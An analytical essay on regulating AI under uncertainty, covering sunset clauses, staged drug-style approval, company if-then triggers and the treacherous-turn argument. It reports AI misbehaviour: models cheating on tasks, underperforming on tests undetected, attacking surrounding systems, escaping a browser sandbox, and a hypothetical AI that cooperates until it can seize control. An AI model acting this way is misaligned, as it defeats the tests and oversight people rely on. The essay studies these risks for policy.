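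In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year federal ban on assault weapons. It banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic guns for civilians, along with magazines that held more than ten rounds, but people could keep the ones they already owned. A 2004 study for the Justice Department, led by the criminologist Christopher Koper, found that any effect on gun violence would probably be small, and that it was too early for a definitive judgment because so many of the older magazines were still in use. Ten years was therefore too short to test the law properly.

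In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension. But the senators had attached it to a bill that they then rejected, the House never voted on it, and the ban expired in September. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed both houses to repeal it, and the same 52 senators could have stopped them, so the expiry date did more than the evidence to decide the outcome.

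A sunset clause favors whoever benefits when the legislature does nothing. For AI, this depends on whether the thing that expires is a restriction or a permission:

| Provision | If nobody acts | Who must win approval |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent restriction | The restriction continues | Those who want fewer limits |
| Expiring restriction | The restriction ends | Those who want to keep the limits |
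| Permanent permission | Use continues | Those who want to stop the use |
| Expiring permission | Use ends | Those who want the use to continue |

If a safety duty for AI developers expired after five years, they could escape it by blocking the vote to renew it. If their licenses expired instead, they would have to show that their systems still deserved approval. Aviation has a similar rule for the software tools that engineers use to certify aircraft systems. According to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a tool's approval lapses when its working environment changes, unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. The paper proposes the same approach for the documents that tell AI systems how to behave.

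Canada's banking law puts pressure on both the government and the banks to have it revised on time. Governing's *Closing the Policy Lag in Changing and Challenging Times* praises the drafters of the first Bank Act for requiring regular revision, which in effect made the law a prototype. Under the modern act, banks must stop doing business on a set date unless Parliament renews their authority, and neither side could accept that. An AI law would create similar pressure if a developer's duties and its license expired on the same day. But the threat would be less believable while many people still thought the country could manage without the product.

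### Rules that produce evidence first

Some scholars want the first rules for a new technology to focus on learning what it does. *Towards a Theory of Dynamic Regulation* (Hurwitz and Manne, 2023) describes regulation as a process of discovery. It notes that Congress usually expects agencies to reduce uncertainty, and argues that agencies should accept it and design rules around it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* suggests four levels. At the lowest, an agency asks whether it needs a rule at all and learns from earlier rules. At higher levels, it may design a rule so that it can test the effects and easily make changes.

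Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to AI in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. They argue that policy should be based on evidence and also help to produce it. For example, governments could encourage developers to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. Governments could also protect independent researchers, who may otherwise lose their accounts or be sued for looking for faults in a company's model.

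Several of the same people worked on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. It recommends greater transparency, whistleblower protection, outside assessments and a system for reporting harmful incidents. One of its historical examples is the tobacco industry, which kept its research on the dangers of smoking from the public for decades, so regulators could not use that evidence until long after it existed. California then passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

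Disclosure rules are less burdensome than a ban or a long delay, and a government can easily repeal them. They also appeal to people with very different estimates of the danger, because someone who expects no catastrophe can still want to know how often models fail. A regulator can receive sensitive information confidentially if companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help attackers.

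The main weakness is that reports don't restrict anything. In the earlier permit example, the half-reliable test was worth 0.86 because the regulator would refuse any system that failed. If the regulator would permit failing systems anyway, the test would be worth nothing. An early AI law that only asks for information could become another program of studies that nobody uses to change a rule. To avoid this, the law should also name an official who must respond to the reports by a fixed date, and let outsiders go to court if that official doesn't.

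## Approval in stages and restrictions that start at preset triggers

Staged approval and preset triggers go further than disclosure rules because they specify in advance how the evidence will be acted on. AI companies have included both in their own policies, and in 2026 two of them had to decide how far to hold themselves to restrictions they had written earlier.

### Drug trials

Drug licensing is the best-known form of staged approval. In the United States, a company first tests a drug on animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to give it to people. The FDA gives these rough figures for what follows:

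| Phase | People in the trial | What the company needs to learn | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Whether people tolerate the drug, and at what dose | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work, and its common side effects | 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works in a larger controlled trial, and its less common side effects | 25–30% |

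By these figures, only about 1 drug in 16 gets through all three phases, and most of the others fail before more than a few hundred people have taken them. The burden of proof is on the company, which since 1962 has had to give the FDA substantial evidence that a drug works before it can sell the drug. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can order more studies.

Full trials take years, and some patients would die before a trial finished. In 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA created accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early measure, such as tumor shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

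In February 2011, the FDA used this process to approve Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In a trial of 463 women who had given birth early before, 36% of those who took the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of the others. In March 2019, the manufacturer announced the results of the confirming trial, which covered about 1,700 women. Of those who took the hormone, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who took a placebo, and the babies in the hormone group were no healthier.

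The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October. Agency staff proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer used its right to a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. Doctors had been able to prescribe Makena for 12 years, including four after the confirming trial failed.

The provisional approval also made the confirmatory trial harder to run. American doctors had come to regard the hormone as standard care, and few of their patients would accept a chance of getting a placebo. The researchers therefore recruited about three-quarters of the women abroad, and the manufacturer then argued that the results might not apply to American women at higher risk. A regulator that provisionally allowed chatbots in schools could have the same trouble a few years later finding schools without them for comparison.

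Congress changed the procedure in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have the confirming trial under way before approval, and the company must report on the trial's progress every six months. If the trial fails, the company gets a notice, a meeting and a written appeal instead of a formal hearing. This should make withdrawal faster, but officials still have to start it over the objections of patients and doctors who believe in the drug.

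### Staged approval for AI

*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, proposes FDA-style approval gates for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers would have to show that a model is safe enough to pass. Regulators would learn of large training runs in advance, examine developers' evidence directly, and keep monitoring models after release. Developers would pay part of the cost of this monitoring, just as drug companies' fees help fund the FDA.

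Some features of drug licensing are hard to apply to AI. A company asks the FDA to approve a drug for a particular condition, so everyone knows what the trial has to measure, while a general-purpose model has no defined set of uses. A drug also stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing their models. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA addresses this second problem by letting the manufacturer define in advance which changes its algorithm may undergo and what level of performance would require it to return to the agency, as Zietsman describes. That works for a program that reads X-rays, because the manufacturer can measure how often it is right.

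Companies already use stages internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: researchers train and test a model in sealed environments, employees use it for practical work, and then the public gets access. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring in the first stage, when it knows least about how the model will behave, and more on the model's good behavior later. It says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The main difference from drug licensing is that OpenAI reviews its own models.

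### What a clean stage proves

Suppose a stage ends with no harm in *n* independent uses. If each use has probability *p* of causing harm, the probability of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate of harm would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

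If no one in a trial of 3,000 patients is injured, the upper bound on the injury rate is 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, the trial result is consistent with as many as 10,000 injuries. This is why the FDA keeps collecting reports of injuries after approval.

By the same formula, after *n* clean uses, the expected number of harms in the next *N* uses could be as high as 3*N*/*n*. If each stage is ten times as large as the last, that limit is 30, however many stages have already gone well. Getting it below 0.01 would take a trial more than 300 times as large as the use that followed it. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the clean record can't show that. Staging therefore limits how many people a bad product hurts before someone notices, but it can't rule out a harm that society could not tolerate even once.

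The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trial. Suppose a model could do serious harm only when it came across a badly protected power grid, and that this happened in 1 of every 100,000 uses during a trial of a million uses. The trial then contained about ten opportunities for harm. Ten opportunities without harm put the chance of harm per opportunity below about 26%. If the model came across such grids in 1 of every 100 uses after release, the trial would be consistent with 2,600 harms per million uses, whereas the 3/*n* calculation would have given an upper bound of 3.

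If a system never has the opportunity to cause a particular harm during a trial, the trial puts no upper bound on the risk of that harm. A million harmless conversations with a model that can't design a virus provide no evidence about whether a successor that can will be safe. Tests of one agent at a time can't show what a thousand agents would do together. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, a sensible precaution after the attack on Hugging Face, but this makes good behavior in training weak evidence of how a model will behave online.

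A million uses of one model may not be independent of each other. If a certain phrase always makes the model misbehave but nobody has typed it yet, the whole record could be clean. Failures could then begin in large numbers on the day someone posts the phrase online. Drug trials have less of this problem because patients' bodies differ.

Testers can partly make up for all this by creating the dangerous opportunity themselves. They might give a model a fake power grid to attack, or ask it for help with a weapon. The result then depends on what the model can do, and restrictions can start when that ability appears, before anyone is harmed. Triggers for AI generally work this way.

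### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) describes a kind of commitment that a company or government can make. If an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and development or release will wait until they are. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The protections would have to stop users from getting that help and prevent theft of the model.

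People who disagree about AI's future can still agree to require protections once a system reaches a specified capability. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away gives up very little by promising to act when it arrives, and someone who thinks it will arrive next year gets a promise they expect to matter soon. The two don't have to agree on the probability first, but they do have to agree on the test and on which protections are enough, and their answers will depend partly on how large they think the danger is.

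Organizations that only use AI can adopt triggers too. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that ministries, courts and other public bodies decide in advance which capabilities or patterns of incidents will automatically bring in closer human oversight or suspend a system. These bodies would review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier hasn't tested the proposal, but one practical advantage is that an agency can stop using a system without the developer's consent.

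Anthropic adopted the first prominent policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modeled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level paired a degree of capability with the protections it required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

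Such a trigger has to operate before the model becomes dangerous, but a company can't test continuously during training. Anthropic promised to test each time a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold safety margin between the capabilities that would activate the trigger and the dangerous ones.

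The sixfold safety margin is wider than the fourfold gap between tests, so a test should set off the alarm before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose that a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so that the alarm level is 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests at just under 100 units and finds nothing. The next test, at just under 400 units, sets off the alarm, and effective compute could still grow by half before the model became dangerous. But if Anthropic has misjudged the distance and danger really begins at 300 units, the model becomes dangerous between the two tests. The margin rests on an estimate of how abilities grow with computing power, which developers predict poorly. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month interval between tests to six months.

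### Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the pledge to pause whenever protections are inadequate. The main reason it gave was that other developers would carry on. It argued that if the most careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strongest protections against theft without government help.

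Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do itself. Its own duties are mainly to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and regular "Risk Reports", some of them with outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal, due by January 2027, to develop an internal method for finding ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward program. The company reported success in October 2026. The result is useful and the goal had a clear measure of success, but the goal as written included no restriction on models if Anthropic missed it.

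Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

He is right about the text, and his reply reveals a weakness in the original pledge. A trigger is supposed to hold even when keeping to it would hurt a company's business. Competition is the main reason a pause would do that, so an exception for competition weakens the pledge in the situation where it is supposed to hold. Anthropic had also kept the power to rewrite the policy, and it has used that power more often lately. Its July 2026 changelog lists four versions in the policy's first 29 months and five more in the next five months.

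Critics object mostly to the loss of the commitment itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin says the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. He adds that a separate framework Anthropic wrote has no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos. thezvi accepts that they were real but thinks other considerations compelled several of them.

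Anthropic's later behavior partly supports both sides. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company delayed its next model by six weeks. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training. Six weeks is a considerable delay when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. So a company without a binding trigger can still choose to wait, but nobody outside Anthropic could have known beforehand whether it would, or could have objected if it hadn't.

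The change could also affect governments. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If lawmakers start from company practice, a weaker company policy may lead to a weaker law. Anthropic's argument supports a stronger law, since a legal trigger would also bind its competitors. Amodei's proposed law would cover internal training as well as releases.

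### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

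The High threshold for cyberattacks led to a dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as a High model. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework required at that level. OpenAI rejected the group's reading. The framework requires those safeguards for large-scale internal use of High cyber models, but the neighboring description of the danger mentions models that can also act on their own for long periods. The dispute matters legally because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which also gives them a reason to write vague frameworks.

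In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

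On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused the internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Read literally, the framework required more than a slowdown for a Critical model, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was one.

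OpenAI reached that conclusion by September 1. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had broken out of a well-defended web browser and taken control of the computer beneath it, using previously unknown flaws. By then the company had strengthened its safeguards, and it judged that these "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. At first it gave the strongest cyber functions only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI also went ahead because it believed defenders should have such tools before attackers do.

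OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests that tried to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement over the 59% refused by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. OpenAI therefore also relies on separate programs that check requests and on tighter limits for suspicious accounts.

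It also tested whether the models would attack the systems around them instead of solving a very hard assigned problem. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 tests without an attempt would put Astra's rate below about 3% in similar situations. Such results call for caution, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do badly on a test without being caught when testers told it to.

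The trigger led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, spend heavily on security and monitoring, and keep Astra's most dangerous functions from most customers. The company would probably have done less if it had not publicly defined a threshold. Yet only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI decided for itself when the threshold had been reached and when the safeguards were good enough.

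*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had pointed to the second of these decisions a year earlier, complaining that a promise to sufficiently minimize a risk could apply to any level of danger and doesn't set a standard. The original rule, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was more definite. It allowed the release only of models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, though OpenAI also assigned the scores. *Path to Astra* lists the dangers that the safeguards had to cover but gives no measurable level of protection that they had to reach.

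OpenAI was also changing the rule while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. There are good reasons to revise a rule written before anyone had seen such a model, but a developer that rewrites a trigger just as its own model reaches it will struggle to persuade outsiders that the trigger restrained the developer.

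Outsiders also couldn't easily tell who was making the assessment, whereas in drug licensing the public knows which agency is responsible. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for such assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Buffers on the banking model

Company triggers apply to one model at a time. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that a regulator also monitor the whole industry, using a method borrowed from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international agreement Basel III introduced a capital buffer that changes with the economy. When lending grows unusually fast, a regulator can make banks hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. When the boom ends, the regulator lifts the requirement so that banks can absorb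 losses and keep lending.

For AI, the buffer would consist of precautions. During a surge in capabilities, developers would have to test more, pay for more independent audits, isolate their models more strictly and release them more slowly. The requirements would loosen in calmer periods, which Mehta thinks would help them survive changes of government. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, and would begin as a voluntary trial.

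The size of each developer's buffer would depend partly on a measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

Compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective compute used to train the model. *A* is how independently the model can act, and *R* is how many systems and people it can reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If a company connected a model to four times as many systems, the measure would quadruple without any change to the model. This is an improvement on thresholds based only on training.

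Mehta would also count the hours experts had spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. As an illustration, an hour with full access to the model's internal workings might count as 1, and an hour from an equally independent expert with only the public version as 0.2. A third score would measure how consistently the model behaved safely under pressure.

The signal for tightening everyone's buffers is a "Capability Surge Index", based on how fast the leading developers' total compute at risk is rising. The index can fall during a surge because Mehta defines *A* relative to the most independent system yet seen, so a more independent system lowers the scores of all the others. Suppose three developers have equally powerful models, each with an *A* of 1. If one of them introduces a model that can act twice as independently, the new model scores 1 and the other two fall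 to 0.5. With computing power and reach unchanged, the total drops by a third. Mehta adds two faster signals, from tests of dangerous capabilities and from the trend in benchmark scores. These would probably catch the surge, but a fixed scale for *A* would be simpler.

Developers would also have reason to make their numbers look good, as banks have done with estimates of their own risk. The Basel rules limit this by not letting a bank's own method reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring *A* and *R*, publication of both the company's figure and the standard one, and outside audits.

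The index wouldn't tighten the buffers automatically. The regulator would have to respond to it in public but could leave them unchanged. Bank regulators have used this kind of freedom differently. The US Federal Reserve completed its framework for the changing buffer in 2016 and kept the requirement at zero through the rest of the expansion. The Bank of England had raised its requirement to 1%, so it had a buffer to release when the pandemic began in 2020.

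Mehta acknowledges that AI lacks much of what makes the banking rules work. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, and its share and bond prices continuously reflect investors' view of its health, but nobody has comparable measures of a model's danger. AI capabilities can also surge within weeks, while credit booms build over years. And if a bank's buffer is too small, a central bank can lend it money. No institution could do anything similar after a misaligned system had spread, so the precautions would have to be sufficient beforehand.

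## The case that the lesson will come too late

Staged approval, triggers and buffers all use what people learn from one step to decide on the next. Some writers think the worst AI failures won't give anyone that chance. Their argument has three steps:

1. People can learn from an error only if they notice it and survive it.
2. Some failures of advanced AI would stay hidden until nobody could stop them, or would leave nobody to learn from them.
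3. A policy that waits for evidence of harm therefore fails in exactly those cases, however well it works in others.

Someone who favors learning from use could accept all of this and still think such failures are too unlikely to plan for. Most of the dispute is about how likely they are.

### The treacherous turn

In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sealed environment. It behaves better each time they make it more intelligent, so the researchers release it, and it destroys them.

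In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. The AI may plan this from the start, but it need not. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, notes that a weak agent may get more of what it wants by trading with others, while a strong one can take it by force. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal better. Its goal never changed, so the early tests could have measured its behavior accurately and still misled the testers.

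### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. If it is, it shows visible harm in any given year with probability *s*. If it is safe, it never does. After one clean year, the chance that the system is dangerous is

0.2(1 − *s*) / [0.2(1 − *s*) + 0.8]

| Chance of visible harm each year (*s*) | Belief in danger after 1 clean year | After 10 clean years | Clean years needed to reach 1% |
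|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.02% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 8.0% | 31 |
| 0.01 | 19.8% | 18.4% | 320 |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | Never |

Gans's model of learning by doing uses the same formula, with the level of adoption in place of *s*, so a regulator can learn faster by letting more people use the system. That doesn't work for a system that behaves well until misbehaving would succeed. Its *s* stays near zero however many people use it, so its good behavior is almost no evidence of how dangerous it is.

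In practice, a regulator would not know which kind of dangerous system it might be facing. Suppose its 20% estimate of danger combines a 15% chance that the system is clumsy and fails half of all tests with a 5% chance that it is strategic and passes every test. Ten passed tests would nearly rule out the clumsy kind and lower the estimate to 5.9%, but more tests of the same sort would barely lower it further. If developers retrain clumsy systems until they pass, the estimate may stay higher. For example, if retraining made two-thirds of the clumsy systems safe and taught the rest only to pass, 10% of all systems would be dangerous and would still pass every test.

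The treacherous turn is not a reason to delay. In the permit example, waiting a year and getting no evidence was slightly worse than permitting the system at once. Without useful evidence to wait for, the regulator has to rely on its initial estimate. With that example's gain of 3 and loss of 10, it should refuse the system if the chance of danger is above 23%. If the loss were 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.3%. So the treacherous turn justifies a ban only when combined with a claim about how probable or how large the catastrophe is.

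### Signs that people can argue about

People may also see signs of danger without agreeing that it is there. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, thinks people in a group are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone leaves when it rings because they know the others have heard it too.

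He predicts that nothing will play this role for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Experts have often failed to see a breakthrough coming even when they were about to make it themselves. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how someone asks for them. In a survey of 352 researchers, one group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task, said 44 years. (The first group had just answered questions about particular occupations, which may explain some of the gap.)

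Yudkowsky expects people who are waiting for a clear sign to keep waiting, because somebody can always explain a sign away. A comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern making the same point about an early Bing chatbot that threatened its users. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation," and says that what one person sees as a warning, another sees as an easily patched bug.

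The prediction has partly held up. Calls for a slowdown from inside AI companies in 2026 suggest that fear of looking foolish no longer keeps people quiet as it once might have, but governments and companies still don't agree on what to do. Yudkowsky's essay is also about when AGI will arrive, and a regulator may need a rule for a dangerous system without knowing that date.

### One attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity will have only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The book's online material, quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides AI development into a "Before" period, when the AI couldn't kill everyone if it tried, and an "After" period, when it could. Developers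 can run as many experiments as they like in the first period, but their methods then have to work in the second, under conditions they couldn't test beforehand.

Earlier experiments can still be useful. NASA tests a space probe thoroughly on the ground, but as *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* points out, nobody can walk over and fix it after launch. Engineers can send it new software, but that helps only while the probe can still receive and carry out instructions. A developer that plans to correct a powerful AI after release similarly assumes that the AI will still accept and carry out corrections.

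Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, asks whether there has to be a first critical try at all. He ties it to the first time, "if there is one," that AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over humanity, roughly the ability to take control whatever people do. The qualification matters for policy because, if people can keep AI systems from ever having that much power, they can go on making mistakes and correcting them.

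The book's website also compares AI with fields that learn well from disasters. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the next seven missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. On this view, people could notice and survive an AI accident and still learn very little from it.

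### Warnings that people ignore

Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, doubts that governments would respond properly even to a clear warning. He points to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious to study them. Few scientists do this research, and the industry behind it is tiny compared with AI. After COVID-19 killed millions, governments had good reason to restrict the research whether or not a laboratory caused the pandemic, but they continued to fund it. Soares concludes that they are unlikely to manage the much harder task of restraining AI.

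The book's website adds that a disaster clear enough to alarm everyone would probably come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes. If a terrorist used AI to start a plague, companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

COVID-19 is only one case, and perhaps an unusual one. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* replies that the public never clearly connected the pandemic with American gain-of-function laboratories. It predicts that AI research would be nearly shut down if the media could blame an AI company for millions of deaths. By 2025 the US government also seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, so the warning may have had some effect, about five years late. Soares's claim is therefore less certain than the point that people can't respond to a warning that never comes.

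### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave them unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. The experts think the dilemma could be eased by rules that trigger precautions when new evidence appears and rules that require developers to produce evidence of safety before release.

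In the argument over California's SB 1047, many people calling for "evidence-based policy" also doubted that AI could be catastrophic, according to Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy. They implied that government should leave such risks alone until it learned more. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, answers that policy does need evidence, but that setting the standard of proof too high makes the evidence harder to get.

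One reason is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened people. Researchers study what they can measure easily, such as openly offensive statements, more than they study subtle or slow effects on society. They also depend on the industry for money and jobs. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who signed one call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Such ties don't make the call wrong, but the demand for more proof has a poor history. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco said, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence."

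Casper and colleagues also cite the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth in 1986. Nine successful flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, so the record was never very reassuring. But engineers had warned about the fault that destroyed the shuttle, so Challenger is a better example of people discounting a warning than of a danger that nobody saw coming.

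Their solution depends on what kind of rule a government is considering. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone one. A process rule governs how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt a process rule, since the rule will produce more evidence and imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine, while the United States and the United Kingdom each met one, by having a national AI institute.

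They also expect documents to change behavior. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the record could be used against them in court. If the law requires such records and lets courts compare them across developers, a careless company looks worse than a careful one. The records would lead to stricter rules later only if lawmakers concluded from them that such rules were necessary, so the prospect of stricter rules is a weak objection.

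Process rules help most when a danger leaves traces that nobody has recorded or published. They help much less when a dangerous system behaves well under observation. A regulator would learn from registration that the system exists, and the risk assessment would list many passed tests.

### Warnings from weaker systems

Critics reply that weaker systems with the same faults will appear before dangerous AI does, and will be worse at hiding those faults. Some may even try to take power with little hope of success. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that an AI with a 10% chance of succeeding might try anyway if it expected more powerful systems to replace it.

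A series of gradually improving models can reveal a great deal about a dangerous flaw, even if the last model hides it perfectly. Suppose the flaw runs through six generations of models and has a 50% chance of showing in the first, then 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and zero in the next five. It then has an 85% chance of showing before the sixth generation arrives. If it never shows, an initial 20% estimate that the flaw exists falls to 3.6%. If developers skip from the first generation to the sixth, the estimate falls only to 11%.

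The chance of visible misbehavior is clearly not zero for current systems, which favors the critics in this respect. Models have cheated on programming tasks and deceived testers in experiments, and in July 2026 a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face. Bostrom had imagined a spotless record right up to the release. But the calculation assumes that each generation has the same flaw as the one before. If a more capable model develops a new flaw, or if retraining removes only the visible part of the old one, earlier generations reveal less about that model.

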